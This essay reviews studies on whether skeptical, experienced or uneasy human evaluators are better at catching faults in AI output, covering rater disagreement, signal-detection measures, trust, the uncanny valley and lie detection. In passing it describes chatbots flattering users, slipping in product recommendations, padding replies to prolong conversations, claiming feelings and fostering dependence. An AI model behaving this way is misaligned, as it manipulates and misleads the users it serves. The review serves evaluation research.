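If one group of raters is simply stricter than another, it should flag nearly everything the other group flags, plus more. In the larger DICES set, Saakyan and colleagues found 130 conversations that a majority of only one cultural group would probably consider unsafe. That group was in India for 107 of the conversations and in the United States for 23. Raters in India being stricter could explain most of this. The 23 conversations that only the US group objected to suggest that the groups also differed somewhat in what they noticed or cared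 about, though chance may have produced a few of them.

Saakyan and colleagues count such items as misses for a panel that lacks the objecting group. By that measure, panels would misjudge roughly 10% of the items in most of the datasets, or about 3% under a stricter threshold. But this assumes that the objecting group is right. In one of their examples, all five raters from countries with more traditional values called a comment criticising the Roman Catholic Church offensive, while none of the eight from more secular countries did. All the raters could presumably see the criticism, so they probably disagreed about whether it was acceptable.

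Raters' comments can show what they reacted to. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues had 637 people judge 1,000 AI-generated images along with the prompts that produced them. Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, and could add a comment. Many of their 5,372 comments were about things the rating form did not cover. Fear was the emotion they mentioned most often, and some called images sad, disgusting or uncanny.

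Raters also interpreted the same kind of flaw differently. One dismissed a distorted face as harmless, while another took the distortion in a different image as a sign of pain. Some objected to an offensive prompt even when the image was innocent. A researcher who saw only the scores could think a rater had found a harmful image when the rater was objecting to the prompt or to a badly drawn face.

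The comments also contained moral language more often than the prompts did (24% against 7%). Raters who wrote about care, equality or purity (a moral concern linked to disgust) tended to give higher harm scores. However, Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify these themes, and it was poor at recognising purity in a separate test. Raters commented on only 17% of the images they judged, and a third of raters never commented, so the reasons come mainly from those who chose to explain their scores.

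Wang and colleagues also found that women gave higher harm scores than men, with a smaller gap between their scores for harm to themselves and harm to others. To test whether women were reacting to images of women in particular, the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images and repeated the comparison. The difference between men and women hardly changed. A generally different standard more easily explains this than a special ability to spot harms to women, though women could also be more alert to several other kinds of harm.

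The lynching reply is more likely to contain a problem that some raters missed, because a person who doesn't recognise the reference sees only a friendly answer. Homan and colleagues point out that people without the relevant experience may be unable to detect coded racist language. But lack of knowledge can also lead raters to flag more outputs. The researchers suggest that South Asian women may have lacked the cultural context for some of the conversations on which they disagreed most with other raters.

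A researcher could explain the reference to the raters who had passed the reply and ask them to judge it again. Those who changed their minds had missed something, while those who understood the reference and still found the reply acceptable were applying a different standard. The researcher could also ask Black people who had not taken part in the rating whether the reply would hurt or frighten them. If they said it would, that would be better evidence of harm than more flags from the original raters.

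DICES has a partial answer key, because safety specialists also labelled the 350 conversations. They disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations the specialists said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. If the specialists are right, the typical rater misses many unsafe conversations, and people who object more than average might often be correct. But these specialists also write the rating guidelines, so their labels show what breaks the company's rules, which may differ from what harms people. Researchers could use the labels to calculate each rater's sensitivity and criterion, but the published design had no measure of trust in AI.

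### What a panel of three to five can show

With this much disagreement, a small panel's verdict depends partly on which raters happen to be chosen. Since 61 of 96 raters called the lynching reply unsafe, a random panel of five from a similar population would reach a majority for "unsafe" about 74% of the time. That chance would be about 25% for five White raters and 84% for five Black raters, if each group objected at the rate seen in DICES.

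*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to show that collecting more ratings from the same people does not solve the problem. The researchers created two imaginary AI models from real human ratings. One reproduced the ratings of people drawn from the same pool, and the other did the same except that the researchers randomly altered 30% of its responses. They then measured how many ratings a test needed to reliably detect that the altered model was worse.

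The researchers ran the simulation on DICES in two ways. One tracked each rater across conversations, so a strict person stayed strict. The other drew raters afresh for every conversation, as though their habits did not carry over. With 5,000 ratings, the probability of getting such a difference by chance was 4.5% when the simulation tracked raters and 1.9% when it did not, so ignoring people's habits made the result look more certain than it was. When the simulation tracked raters, the smallest tests that worked used 40 or 100 raters per conversation, depending on how the researchers scored the models.

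Using more raters per item is not always the best use of a budget. In a simulation based on a dataset of toxic comments, one rater per comment worked best for several measures based on the most common label, because the budget could then cover more comments. But the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch, and when the simulation accounted for this, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to between 1,000 and 2,500. Pandita and colleagues also repeated the simulation with DICES cut down to five raters, but it could only reuse those five people's ratings, so it cannot show how a sixth person would have rated the items.

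If a developer has five evaluators who are skeptical of AI and five who are comfortable with it each judge 350 conversations, the developer gets 3,500 ratings from only ten people. If the skeptics flag more, one or two unusually strict individuals may be responsible. Adding conversations would measure the same ten people more precisely, but the developer would have to recruit more people of both kinds to find out whether skepticism made the difference.

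## Do people who distrust AI catch more of its errors?

*Bias in the Loop*, by Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, comes closest to such a comparison. In its experiment, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, and 1,230 of them had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The half of this smaller group with less favourable attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures.

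### Checking ten emissions figures

Beck and colleagues first surveyed 3,187 US residents on the recruitment platform Prolific, a sample matching the adult population in age, sex and ethnicity. Six questions on seven-point scales measured attitudes to AI and automation. A week later, the researchers invited everyone to what looked like an unrelated task. Only 39% completed it, so the researchers recruited another 1,554 people who had not taken the survey.

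Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a claim about one value, and marked each claim correct or incorrect. One example was that, according to the AI, a company's indirect emissions in 2020 were 533 tonnes. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, without using an AI, so that they could decide which ones were wrong, and they imitated mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Some wrong values came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. Others were mistyped or broke a rule in the instructions, such as the rule that a value must cover the whole company.

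The first three claims were either all correct or all wrong, at random. Only the other seven counted towards a participant's score, and four of them were wrong and three correct. The researchers also required a random half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected one, and offered a random half a bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%.

The bonus and the first three claims made little difference to how well people did, but their attitudes to AI mattered. The half of the surveyed participants with less favourable attitudes rejected more claims, both wrong and correct, than the other half. Favourable attitudes were still linked to more missed errors and lower accuracy in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics,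 though men were also more accurate than women and people over 34 missed fewer errors than younger ones. They show the size of the attitude gap in charts but don't give figures for it.

The people who had not taken the survey performed like the favourable half. Beck and colleagues suggest that they represent the workers a developer would normally get from such a platform, in which case an ordinary panel already leans towards trusting AI. But the survey sample was representative of US adults, so a group with the same mix of attitudes should have scored between the two halves. The people who had not taken the survey may have liked AI more than average, or people who return for a second task a week later may be more careful than most, whatever they think of AI.

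### Better judgment or more objections?

In the abstract of the version that *Harvard Data Science Review* published in April 2026, Beck and colleagues write that skeptical participants "detected errors more reliably". The skeptics' higher accuracy does not establish this, because most of the scored values were wrong, so a habit of objecting raised scores. Someone who rejected every value would have scored 57%, not far below the average of about 67%.

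Evaluators A and B, who are equally good at telling faulty answers from sound ones but differ in how readily they object, show how much the error rate matters:

| Share of items that are faulty | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 76% |
| 42% | 77% | 77% |
| 57% (four in seven) | 73% | 78% |

B, who objects more, looks better than A in a test like Beck and colleagues' but much worse in one where faults are as rare as they might be in a finished product. If the skeptical participants resembled B, they would have caught more errors, rejected more correct values and been more accurate, which matches the published results.

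Another result from the same experiment suggests that people who distrusted AI did more than object readily. Participants who had to type in the right value after each rejection rejected fewer claims, both wrong and correct, than those who could reject a claim with one click. They scored 68%, compared with 66% for the one-click group, and the regression found no difference between the two. If readiness to object were all that mattered, the group that objected less should have been slightly less accurate. Objecting more therefore went with better accuracy when people did it out of distrust, but not when they did it because objecting was easy. This is only indirect evidence. Having to find the right value may have made people check more carefully, which would have hidden any accuracy they lost by objecting less.

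A direct answer would require each group's sensitivity and criterion, which Beck and colleagues do not calculate. Even if they did, the false-alarm rate would be based on only three correct values. Only 21% of participants accepted one of these, from a table in a BlackBerry report, because recognising it as correct required knowledge of two different ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. That one table can account for much of the false-alarm rate, and it measures knowledge of carbon accounting more than attitudes to AI.

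The large number of participants makes it unlikely that a few unusual people produced the difference, but the four errors may not be typical of AI errors in general. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of the values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules. Beck and colleagues do not break these rates down by attitude, so skeptics may have been better only at catching mistakes that anyone could find by comparing two numbers, which a developer can catch in other ways.

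The researchers also measured participants' attitudes toward AI but could not assign them. People who distrust AI may differ from people who like it in education, skill with numbers, or how carefully they do paid work, and the regression controlled for none of these. If skeptics did better because they were more careful, a developer would do well to recruit careful people regardless of their attitudes toward AI.

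Beck and colleagues advise measuring evaluators' relevant attitudes in advance and choosing a varied group rather than a panel of skeptics. They also warn that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may overlook errors when they evaluate systems themselves.

### Why distrust might make people check better

People who expect errors may look harder for them. That would raise their sensitivity, unlike lowering their criterion for flagging an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a version of this idea on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written financial summaries and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When told that the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, so misplaced trust reduced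 the checking it needed to find errors. The paper acknowledges that this is not direct evidence about people.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitudes were still linked to accuracy after controlling for time spent on the task, so skeptics did not do better simply by working longer. They may have used the time differently, for instance by finding the right value themselves before reading the claim. The experiment recorded how long people spent on each screen but not what they did there.

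People may also learn distrust during a task, in which case a developer would not need to recruit distrustful evaluators. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how well this works in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, the chatbot was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on it.

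When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one. Their trust started high and fell only when they had evidence of mistakes. This may be why three wrong claims in a row had no lasting effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment, where people had to spot the errors unaided.

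Evaluators often work without feedback too, since nobody yet knows which of a new model's answers are faulty. So an evaluator who starts out trusting the system may never learn to doubt it, which is probably the best argument for recruiting people who already do.

But distrust may be the wrong trait to recruit for. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the people who best resisted persuasion had a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy thinking hard. Such people can also like AI. If they are somewhat more common among skeptics, that could explain the skeptics' advantage in Beck and colleagues' data, which did not include this trait. Resisting persuasion also differs somewhat from detecting errors, because someone who is hard to persuade may resist good advice too.

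People can accept wrong answers for reasons other than trust. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people became less willing to admit ignorance once an AI had offered an answer, in a test where the AI was almost always wrong. The paper does not establish why. People may have trusted the AI, having an answer in front of them may have made it seem less risky to commit to one, or fluent wording may have kept them from noticing their own uncertainty. Skepticism would give an evaluator some protection against the first of these and perhaps none against the other two.

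### Trust and missed errors in other studies

In other research, people who trust an AI system more also tend to report fewer of its errors, though it is often unclear which came first. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers one item each: a picture and a description of some conduct, an AI model's verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

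Workers who reported an error tended to have lower trust (a correlation of −0.45) and, less strongly, to disagree with the verdict (−0.29). Those who missed a planted error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7 on average, close to the 3.23 average among those who had read sound reasoning. Those who caught the error averaged 1.99.

Park and colleagues asked about errors before they asked about trust, so these figures may reflect people losing trust after finding a mistake rather than trusting people overlooking errors. The correlation also combines responses to sound and flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning leads more people to report errors and makes them less trusting, so the two answers would be related even if everyone had started with the same attitude. Beck and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring general attitudes a week earlier and giving everyone the same seven scored claims.

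One of Park and colleagues' results counts against treating trust as the main cause. When they added phrases such as "without doubt" to make some of the reasoning sound confident, workers reported errors in 40.5% of the confident items, compared with 47% of the neutral ones. The workers' self-reported trust averaged 2.70 in both cases. A developer who screened evaluators for trust would therefore not necessarily screen out people whom a confident tone can sway.

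Workers reported an error in 69% of the items with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound items. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for inventions and 0.7 for missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning from six AI models that Park and colleagues examined. A skeptic can check a statement on the page, but noticing an omission requires knowing what should be there. In the example of the tenant facing eviction, the housing lawyer noticed the omitted filing deadline by using knowledge that general distrust of chatbots would not have provided.

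Manipulation is another fault that trusting users may overlook. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 young adults about 11 pairs of chatbot replies. One reply in each pair was manipulative and the other neutral, but the researchers did not tell the participants this. Of the 34, 31 objected to a reply that slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep. Only half objected to one that flattered the user, and 19 objected to one that was padded to prolong the conversation.

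Shi and colleagues used participants' comments to identify several reasons people missed manipulation. Some trusted the chatbot's replies without question, some were concentrating on the task in the scenario, and others saw the behaviour as normal for a chatbot. One participant called a reply that praised a user for stopping their medication "heart-warming". That participant had noticed the praise and liked it, as ChatGPT's A/B testers may have done with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

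This is weaker evidence about disposition than Beck and colleagues'. Shi and colleagues did not measure trust before the interviews, and they recruited only people who had used a chatbot at least five times in the past month, which excluded people who avoid AI. The recognition rates cover only the manipulative replies, so they don't show whether the most alert participants were also suspicious of neutral ones. How well people thought they understood AI had no clear link to how much manipulation they recognised. But several spotted a trick because a chatbot had used it on them before, which suggests that this kind of experience helps. One participant suspected that a list of references was invented because ChatGPT had often given her links that did not match its claims.

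### Heavy users can be the best detectors

If experience helps, recruiting people who dislike AI could backfire, because many of them will have used it very little. The strongest evidence that experience helps comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They paid freelancers to read 60 short nonfiction articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, and to say which were which. Of the first five readers, four either did not use language models or did not use them for writing. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and labeled almost every article correctly. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth reader's, who did about as well.

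| Readers | AI articles identified | Human articles mistaken for AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with little or no experience of AI writing | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Five frequent users for writing | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.2 | 0.1 |

The last two columns are calculated from the average rates. The experienced readers caught more AI articles and made far fewer false accusations, whereas a lower criterion would have increased both. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the skeptics had more hits and more false alarms. The inexperienced readers suspected plenty of articles, but for the wrong reasons. They took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, while the experienced readers knew which words AI models overused. The inexperienced readers were also quite confident, rating their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.39 for the experienced readers.

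Russell and colleagues then tested the five experienced readers on 240 more articles, including some by AI models instructed to avoid detection. The readers' majority vote was wrong about only one of all 300 articles. Individual readers were less reliable. One had identified at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but identified only 17% of those from a newer model, o1-pro, and none when o1-pro was instructed to write in a more human way. That reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. Experience with one generation of models can thus mislead an evaluator about the next. All the models in these tests date from 2024.

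Nine readers is a very small sample, and the researchers chose four of the five successful ones because they resembled the first. Recognising AI writing is also a different skill from finding errors in it. Someone may see at once that a chatbot wrote a legal summary and still not notice that it cites a law that does not exist.

The researchers also did not measure what the readers thought of AI. People can use a system every day and still distrust it, and someone who earns a living by correcting AI-generated text has probably seen many of its mistakes. The ideal evaluator might be a heavy user who expects the next answer to be wrong. Testing this would require having both skeptical and comfortable people, with and without much experience of AI, judge the same outputs. Without such a test, a developer who wants skeptics would do better to look for them among frequent users than among people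 who avoid AI.

### When distrust leads people to reject good output

Distrust can also be undeserved. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an automated tool after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and to judge it more harshly than a person who makes the same ones. People can do this even when the tool outperforms humans overall, Beck and colleagues note in their review of the research. An evaluator with this tendency might find one false statement in a chatbot's answer and then reject the next ten answers, whatever their quality.

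Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool after seeing it make errors. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

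If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rate, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively, so people undervalued the most reliable version by 18 cents and the least reliable by only 4. Some of this caution was reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and could expect some mistakes. Still, from the most to the least reliable version, their bids fell by 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20, so their doubts only partly matched its performance. The researchers also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, but found no clear difference.

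Many people instead rely on AI too much. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed a chatbot's advice 83% of the time and another person's advice 65% of the time. The same population can show aversion and overreliance, depending on the task and on what people have seen the system do.

Aversion to AI can keep users from using a helpful tool. When evaluators are averse, developers also receive reports about outputs with nothing wrong in them, and these make up a larger share of reports as the system improves. Suppose skeptics object as often as B does, and continue to do so as the share of faulty answers falls from 20% to 2%. About 45% of their reports would concern real faults at first, but only about 6% would by the end. Telling them which reports had proved correct might help them adjust, as feedback did for Jones and colleagues' participants. But in the visual-search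 experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed, feedback also led people to miss more targets when targets were rare. Skeptics who are often told that their objections were mistaken might likewise stop reporting the doubtful cases that the developer recruited them to report.

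## Is unease with humanlike machines a warning or a bias?

An evaluator who feels uneasy about a chatbot may have noticed it manipulating someone, or may dislike any machine that talks like a person. Psychologists have studied who feels this unease and whether anxious people are good at noticing threats, but few of their studies used chatbots. Their results give developers a reason to investigate an evaluator's unease, but little reason to think that uneasy people are better judges.

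### From humanlike faces to humanlike minds

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, but only up to a point. When a robot is realistic enough for its remaining flaws to stand out, people find it eerie. They warm to it again only when they can hardly tell it from a healthy person. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley. One of his examples was a prosthetic hand that looks human but feels robotic.

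*A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) found inconsistent evidence for the uncanny valley, but it found support for the narrower claim that people feel uneasy when humanlike and artificial features clash, as when a lifelike face moves mechanically.

Chatbots can seem to have a mind even though they usually have no face. *Noosemia* (2025) attributes this impression to fluent, responsive dialogue and to users' difficulty explaining it, and treats the impression as separate from the uncanny valley. Other researchers have extended Mori's idea to an "uncanny valley of mind", in which people become uneasy because a machine seems to think and feel.

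Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, tested this extension using only text. In two experiments, 391 German speakers and then 617 people in the United States read about a robot called Ellix. Some read that Ellix could think and feel, others that it was a simple tool. On a seven-point scale of eeriness, the thinking, feeling Ellix averaged 3.38 in the first experiment and 3.78 in the second, compared with 1.91 and 2.40 for the tool. The differences were sizeable (0.98 and 0.74 standard deviations), although even the eerier robot scored below the middle of the scale. Participants had not dealt with Ellix or seen it make a mistake, so a robot's apparent mind can cause unease even when people have seen no fault in it.

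Unease can also be a response to a real abnormality. Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Domain-general and -specific individual difference predictors of an uncanny valley*, had 124 people rate how eerie and strange they found normal and distorted faces, bodies, voices, places and sentences. Moving and rotating the letters of English sentences raised their uncanniness ratings by 1.42 standard deviations. The effect was about half as large for Icelandic, which uses a familiar script, and unclear for Babylonian cuneiform. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* reports that expertise also makes deviations seem more uncanny. This may be why OpenAI's experienced testers felt that GPT-4o's April update was slightly off.

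But Diel and Lewis's participants also found the voices of people with voice disorders much more uncanny than typical voices, by 2.28 standard deviations. Unease can be an accurate sign that something is unusual even when that thing is harmless.

### Who feels it most

MacDorman and Entezari (2015), in *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley*, measured nine traits in US undergraduates, then had about 490 of them rate videos of a robot vacuum cleaner, a humanoid robot, three androids and a man. Diel and Lewis tested some of the same traits, along with others, using photographs of androids.

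| Trait | Correlation with android eeriness (MacDorman and Entezari) | Predicted android uncanniness (Diel and Lewis)? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes to robots | 0.41 | Not tested |
| Disgust, especially at reminders of the body and death | 0.34 | No |
| Belief that humans are fundamentally unlike robots | 0.28 | Not tested |
| Anxiety | 0.18 | No |
| Concern over making mistakes | 0.13 | Not tested |
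| Need for structure | Not tested | No |
| Fear of clowns | Not tested | Yes |

The strongest of these correlations is almost circular, since people who say they wouldn't feel relaxed talking with robots will probably call an android eerie. Even so, attitudes to robots explained only about 17% of the differences in ratings, and anxiety about 3%. Concern over mistakes explained less than 2%, although MacDorman and Entezari had expected perfectionists to be especially good at spotting an android's flaws and therefore more disturbed by it.

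Diel and Lewis's sample gave them only about an even chance of detecting a link with anxiety as weak as the earlier one, so their failure to find one is not strong evidence against it. *Avoidance of Novelty Contributes to the Uncanny Valley* also supports a link with anxiety, based on ratings of objects that were hard to categorise. Diel and Lewis's failure to find a link with disgust is more surprising. They suggest that the earlier study's rating scale favoured such a link because it included the word "repulsive". They also failed to reproduce a link between need for structure and unease with androids. Lischetzke, Hüller and Appel had tested that link in two experiments, with 226 and 336 people, in *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley*.

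In *A challenge to the study of individual differences in uncanny valley sensitivity*, Burleigh (2015) argues that group-level results like these can hide very different individual responses. A developer who wanted uneasy evaluators would therefore do better to ask candidates about humanlike machines than to recruit people who are generally anxious or easily disgusted.

Grundke and colleagues' results suggest that uneasy evaluators would probably object more to everything a chatbot does, and especially to any claim that it has feelings. Negative attitudes to robots correlated with eeriness at 0.43 in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. In the first, people with more negative attitudes found both versions of Ellix eerier, but attitudes made about twice as much difference to ratings of the version that could think and feel. People who liked dealing with technology saw less difference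 in eeriness between the two versions.

### Do anxious people notice threats sooner?

No one in these experiments had to find a fault. Research on social defense theory, which Ein-Dor (2014) sets out in *Facing danger*, has tested whether anxious people are good at finding faults. The theory concerns attachment anxiety, a lasting worry that the people one depends on will leave or fail to help. Ein-Dor proposes that people high in this anxiety act as sentinels who watch for danger, react to unclear signs of it and warn others. In the theory, secure people cooperate well but can be slow to see a threat, while self-reliant, "avoidant" people are quick to find an escape. Ein-Dor therefore expects groups that mix these types to survive danger best.

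In one experiment, groups of three sat in a room that slowly filled with harmless smoke, apparently from a faulty computer. Each additional point on the anxiety scale was associated with noticing the smoke 11.5 seconds sooner. However, every group was exposed to smoke, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

In another experiment, participants believed they had accidentally released a computer virus that erased the researcher's hard drive, and set out to tell the technicians. On the way, people tried to delay them, for example by asking for help with a questionnaire. The more anxious participants allowed fewer delays. Anxious evaluators might similarly be more persistent in reporting a problem, even if they are no better at noticing one.

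Ein-Dor and Adi Perry tested lie detection in two studies. In the first, 202 people watched seven clips, three of which contained a lie with subtle clues. In the second, 58 people watched ten clips without such clues, six of them dishonest. In both studies, more anxious people caught more lies. They were neither better nor worse at recognising true stories, and no faster. Jarrett (2013), in *Anxiously attached people are ace at poker and lie detection*, writes that a greater tendency to call statements lies did not explain the result.

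Jarrett also describes a tournament in which 35 semi-professional poker players won an average of 448 more chips for each additional point of attachment anxiety. The more anxious players may have been better at spotting bluffs, but the study did not test that.

Groups showed a similar pattern. Of 233 people who judged whether speakers were honest, 113 worked alone and the rest worked in 40 small groups. The groups did better than the individuals, and groups with more anxious members did better still. Anxious members may have noticed more, or they may have made the group readier to suspect a lie.

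*Friend or foe?* (Dolan, 2017) describes a shooting experiment that gives better evidence of ability. Using a tablet with a rifle-like sight, 90 participants watched people run between obstacles on a basketball court and had to "shoot" only those carrying guns. Participants high in attachment anxiety and low in avoidance hit more of the armed people and shot at fewer of the unarmed ones, which means they had higher sensitivity (d′), not just a lower criterion for shooting. But this was a single small study, and Ein-Dor said it needed replication. Recognising a gun in someone's hand also takes much less interpretation than recognising manipulation in a friendly reply.

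### Ability or suspicion

Lozano (2021) tried to separate ability from bias in *Anxious to Detect Deceit?*, a doctoral dissertation whose main study was published in a journal in 2023. Lozano had 254 online workers watch 20 one-minute stories, half of them lies, then estimated how much attachment anxiety raised the chance of calling any story a lie (which would be a difference in criterion) and whether it raised that chance more for actual lies than for true stories (which would be a difference in sensitivity).

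More anxious participants were modestly more suspicious but no more accurate. Those one standard deviation above average in anxiety called 65% of the true stories lies, compared with 59% for those one standard deviation below. The dissertation's estimates imply that the same groups caught about 65% and 57% of the actual lies. Sensitivity, the ability to tell lies from true stories, was close to zero in both groups. The criterion was about −0.4 in the more anxious group and −0.2 in the less anxious group, where a lower value means a stronger tendency to answer "lie".

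Lozano's study had more people than any of the earlier ones and gave each person more stories to judge. In Ein-Dor and Perry's first study, one lucky guess could raise a person's hit rate by 33 percentage points. Evaluator C was more sensitive than A with the same false-alarm rate, so Lozano goes too far in arguing that people who can really detect lies should be better at recognising the truth. A fairer objection is that with only four true stories per person, a small rise in false alarms could easily have gone unnoticed.

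Lozano's test is a poor test of whether anxious people make better use of available clues, because the average participant did no better than chance. The videos may have contained few usable clues, or workers paid $2 an hour may not have tried very hard. Still, the results make it unlikely that the more anxious group had an advantage in d′ of more than about 0.2 on these videos, compared with a difference of about 0.6 between A and C.

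Other researchers have found the opposite of what the theory predicts. Lozano describes a 2018 experiment in which 173 Chinese students listened to ten travel stories, half of them invented. The more anxious students were more inclined to believe the stories when accuracy did not affect their pay, and were less accurate when it did. Lozano compared five sets of results and found that they differed by much more than chance would explain, so averaging them would not settle the question.

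These studies don't show that anxious people are better at detecting deception in general. The evidence that they raise the alarm sooner and deliver a warning with less delay is somewhat better, but most of it comes from Ein-Dor and his collaborators.

Attachment anxiety is also different from unease with machines. Jarrett reports that general anxiety did not predict lie detection in Ein-Dor and Perry's work, so this work gives no reason to expect the same skill in people with other worries. Anxiously attached people want closeness and reassurance, and some may welcome a chatbot that is always available and never rejects them. A developer who recruited them to look for emotional manipulation might get evaluators unusually susceptible to it.

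### Sadness, anger and suspicion

Passing moods may affect judgment too. Forgas and East, in *On being happy and gullible* (2008), found that a negative mood made people more skeptical and better at detecting deception, while a positive mood did the reverse. In a later 208-participant experiment by other researchers, happy interviewers were less likely than sad ones to detect deception by friends or strangers.

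Some of this may be suspicion alone. In *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, Forgas describes a related experiment in which people in a low mood judged positive, neutral and negative facial expressions all to be less genuine. They seem to have applied a stricter standard to every expression. Because actors had posed the expressions, the experiment could not show whether a low mood made people better at telling genuine expressions from fake ones.

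Park and Daibo (2014), in *Effects of Anger and Sadness on Detecting Deception*, found that the kind of negative feeling matters when people judge honesty. They had 47 Japanese students write about something that had made them sad or angry, or about an ordinary morning, and then judge four interviews, two of them dishonest. The sad students were right 65.6% of the time, the neutral ones 46.8% and the angry ones 38.3%. Sadness helped about equally with truths and lies, which suggests better judgment rather than just more suspicion. The sad group's lead over the angry group was statistically significant, but its lead over the neutral group was less than one interview per person and not quite significant.

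The sad students paid more attention to what the speakers said, and the angry ones to the speakers' gestures and expressions. This fits the theory in *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection*, which predicts that sad people concentrate on a message's content and happy people on more obvious cues. Text from a chatbot has no gestures to distract anyone, so sadness might help less in judging it.

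Researchers have also had mixed success repeating other findings about mood. Stalder and Cook tested Forgas's finding that happy people are more likely to explain behaviour by someone's character and overlook the circumstances, but reproduced it only among participants who were already having a good day. A developer also can't recruit people for a mood that may pass within hours. If anger and sadness do affect judgment differently, "negative feelings about AI" is too broad a category to recruit from, since it includes both worried and angry people.

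### Which faults could unease reveal?

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether discomfort with a chatbot predicts a fault that someone later confirmed. Researchers have more often studied how discomfort affects people's trust in a system, which is a separate question from whether the system deserves less trust. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) is a systematic review of the effect on trust.

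Unease could help evaluators notice faults in how a chatbot relates to its user. Claimed feelings are the clearest case, because Grundke and colleagues' participants reacted to a machine described as having feelings. False intimacy, such as telling a new user that the two of them share a special bond, is closely related. Unease may help with flattery mainly because people who dislike praise from a machine are less likely to enjoy it and let it pass.

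It is harder to catch a chatbot encouraging users to depend on it. It may do this over weeks, through many replies that each seem harmless, and people who dislike humanlike machines probably won't talk to one for that long. They might be more likely to notice the problem by reading other users' conversations than by having their own.

Unease with humanlike machines doesn't help evaluators find a wrong figure in a financial table or a security hole in code. A wrong figure looks just like a right one, and tables and code don't provoke this unease because they don't seem to have feelings.

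Unease may miss the most serious faults even in a chatbot's manner. If Mori was right that discomfort fades once an imitation is good enough, the most convincing artificial friend would cause less unease than a clumsy one. Grundke and colleagues note that existing machines may not be advanced enough to show whether this happens with machines that appear to have minds. If it does, uneasy evaluators would report awkward attempts at intimacy and miss the ones most likely to deceive users.

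### Turning a feeling into a finding

A developer can't do much with a report that a model feels creepy. The evaluator should first save the passage that caused the feeling, along with the prompt, the rest of the conversation and the model version. Ideally, the evaluator does this before talking to colleagues, whose reactions could change what the evaluator remembers noticing.

Next, the evaluator should say what the model might be doing, in terms that someone else could check. For example, "It expresses sadness when users try to leave, which may keep them talking" can be tested in other conversations, while "It is manipulative" is too vague to test.

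Someone other than the evaluator can then test that prediction. Suppose the tester writes 50 conversations in which the user says goodbye and 50 similar ones in which the user asks another question, then runs each several times because a model can answer the same prompt differently. If the model expresses sadness in 60% of its replies to goodbyes and 4% of its other replies, the evaluator has found a real pattern. If the rates are about equal, the model may still claim feelings too often, but the evaluator was wrong that goodbyes prompt the claims. Running the same prompts on the previous version would show whether the behaviour is new.

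Other suspicions need different comparisons:

| Suspected fault | What to vary | Result that would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The quality of the work the user submits | Poor work gets nearly as much praise as good work |
| Claimed feelings | Whether the user is upset or asks the same thing calmly | The model claims to share the distress of upset users |
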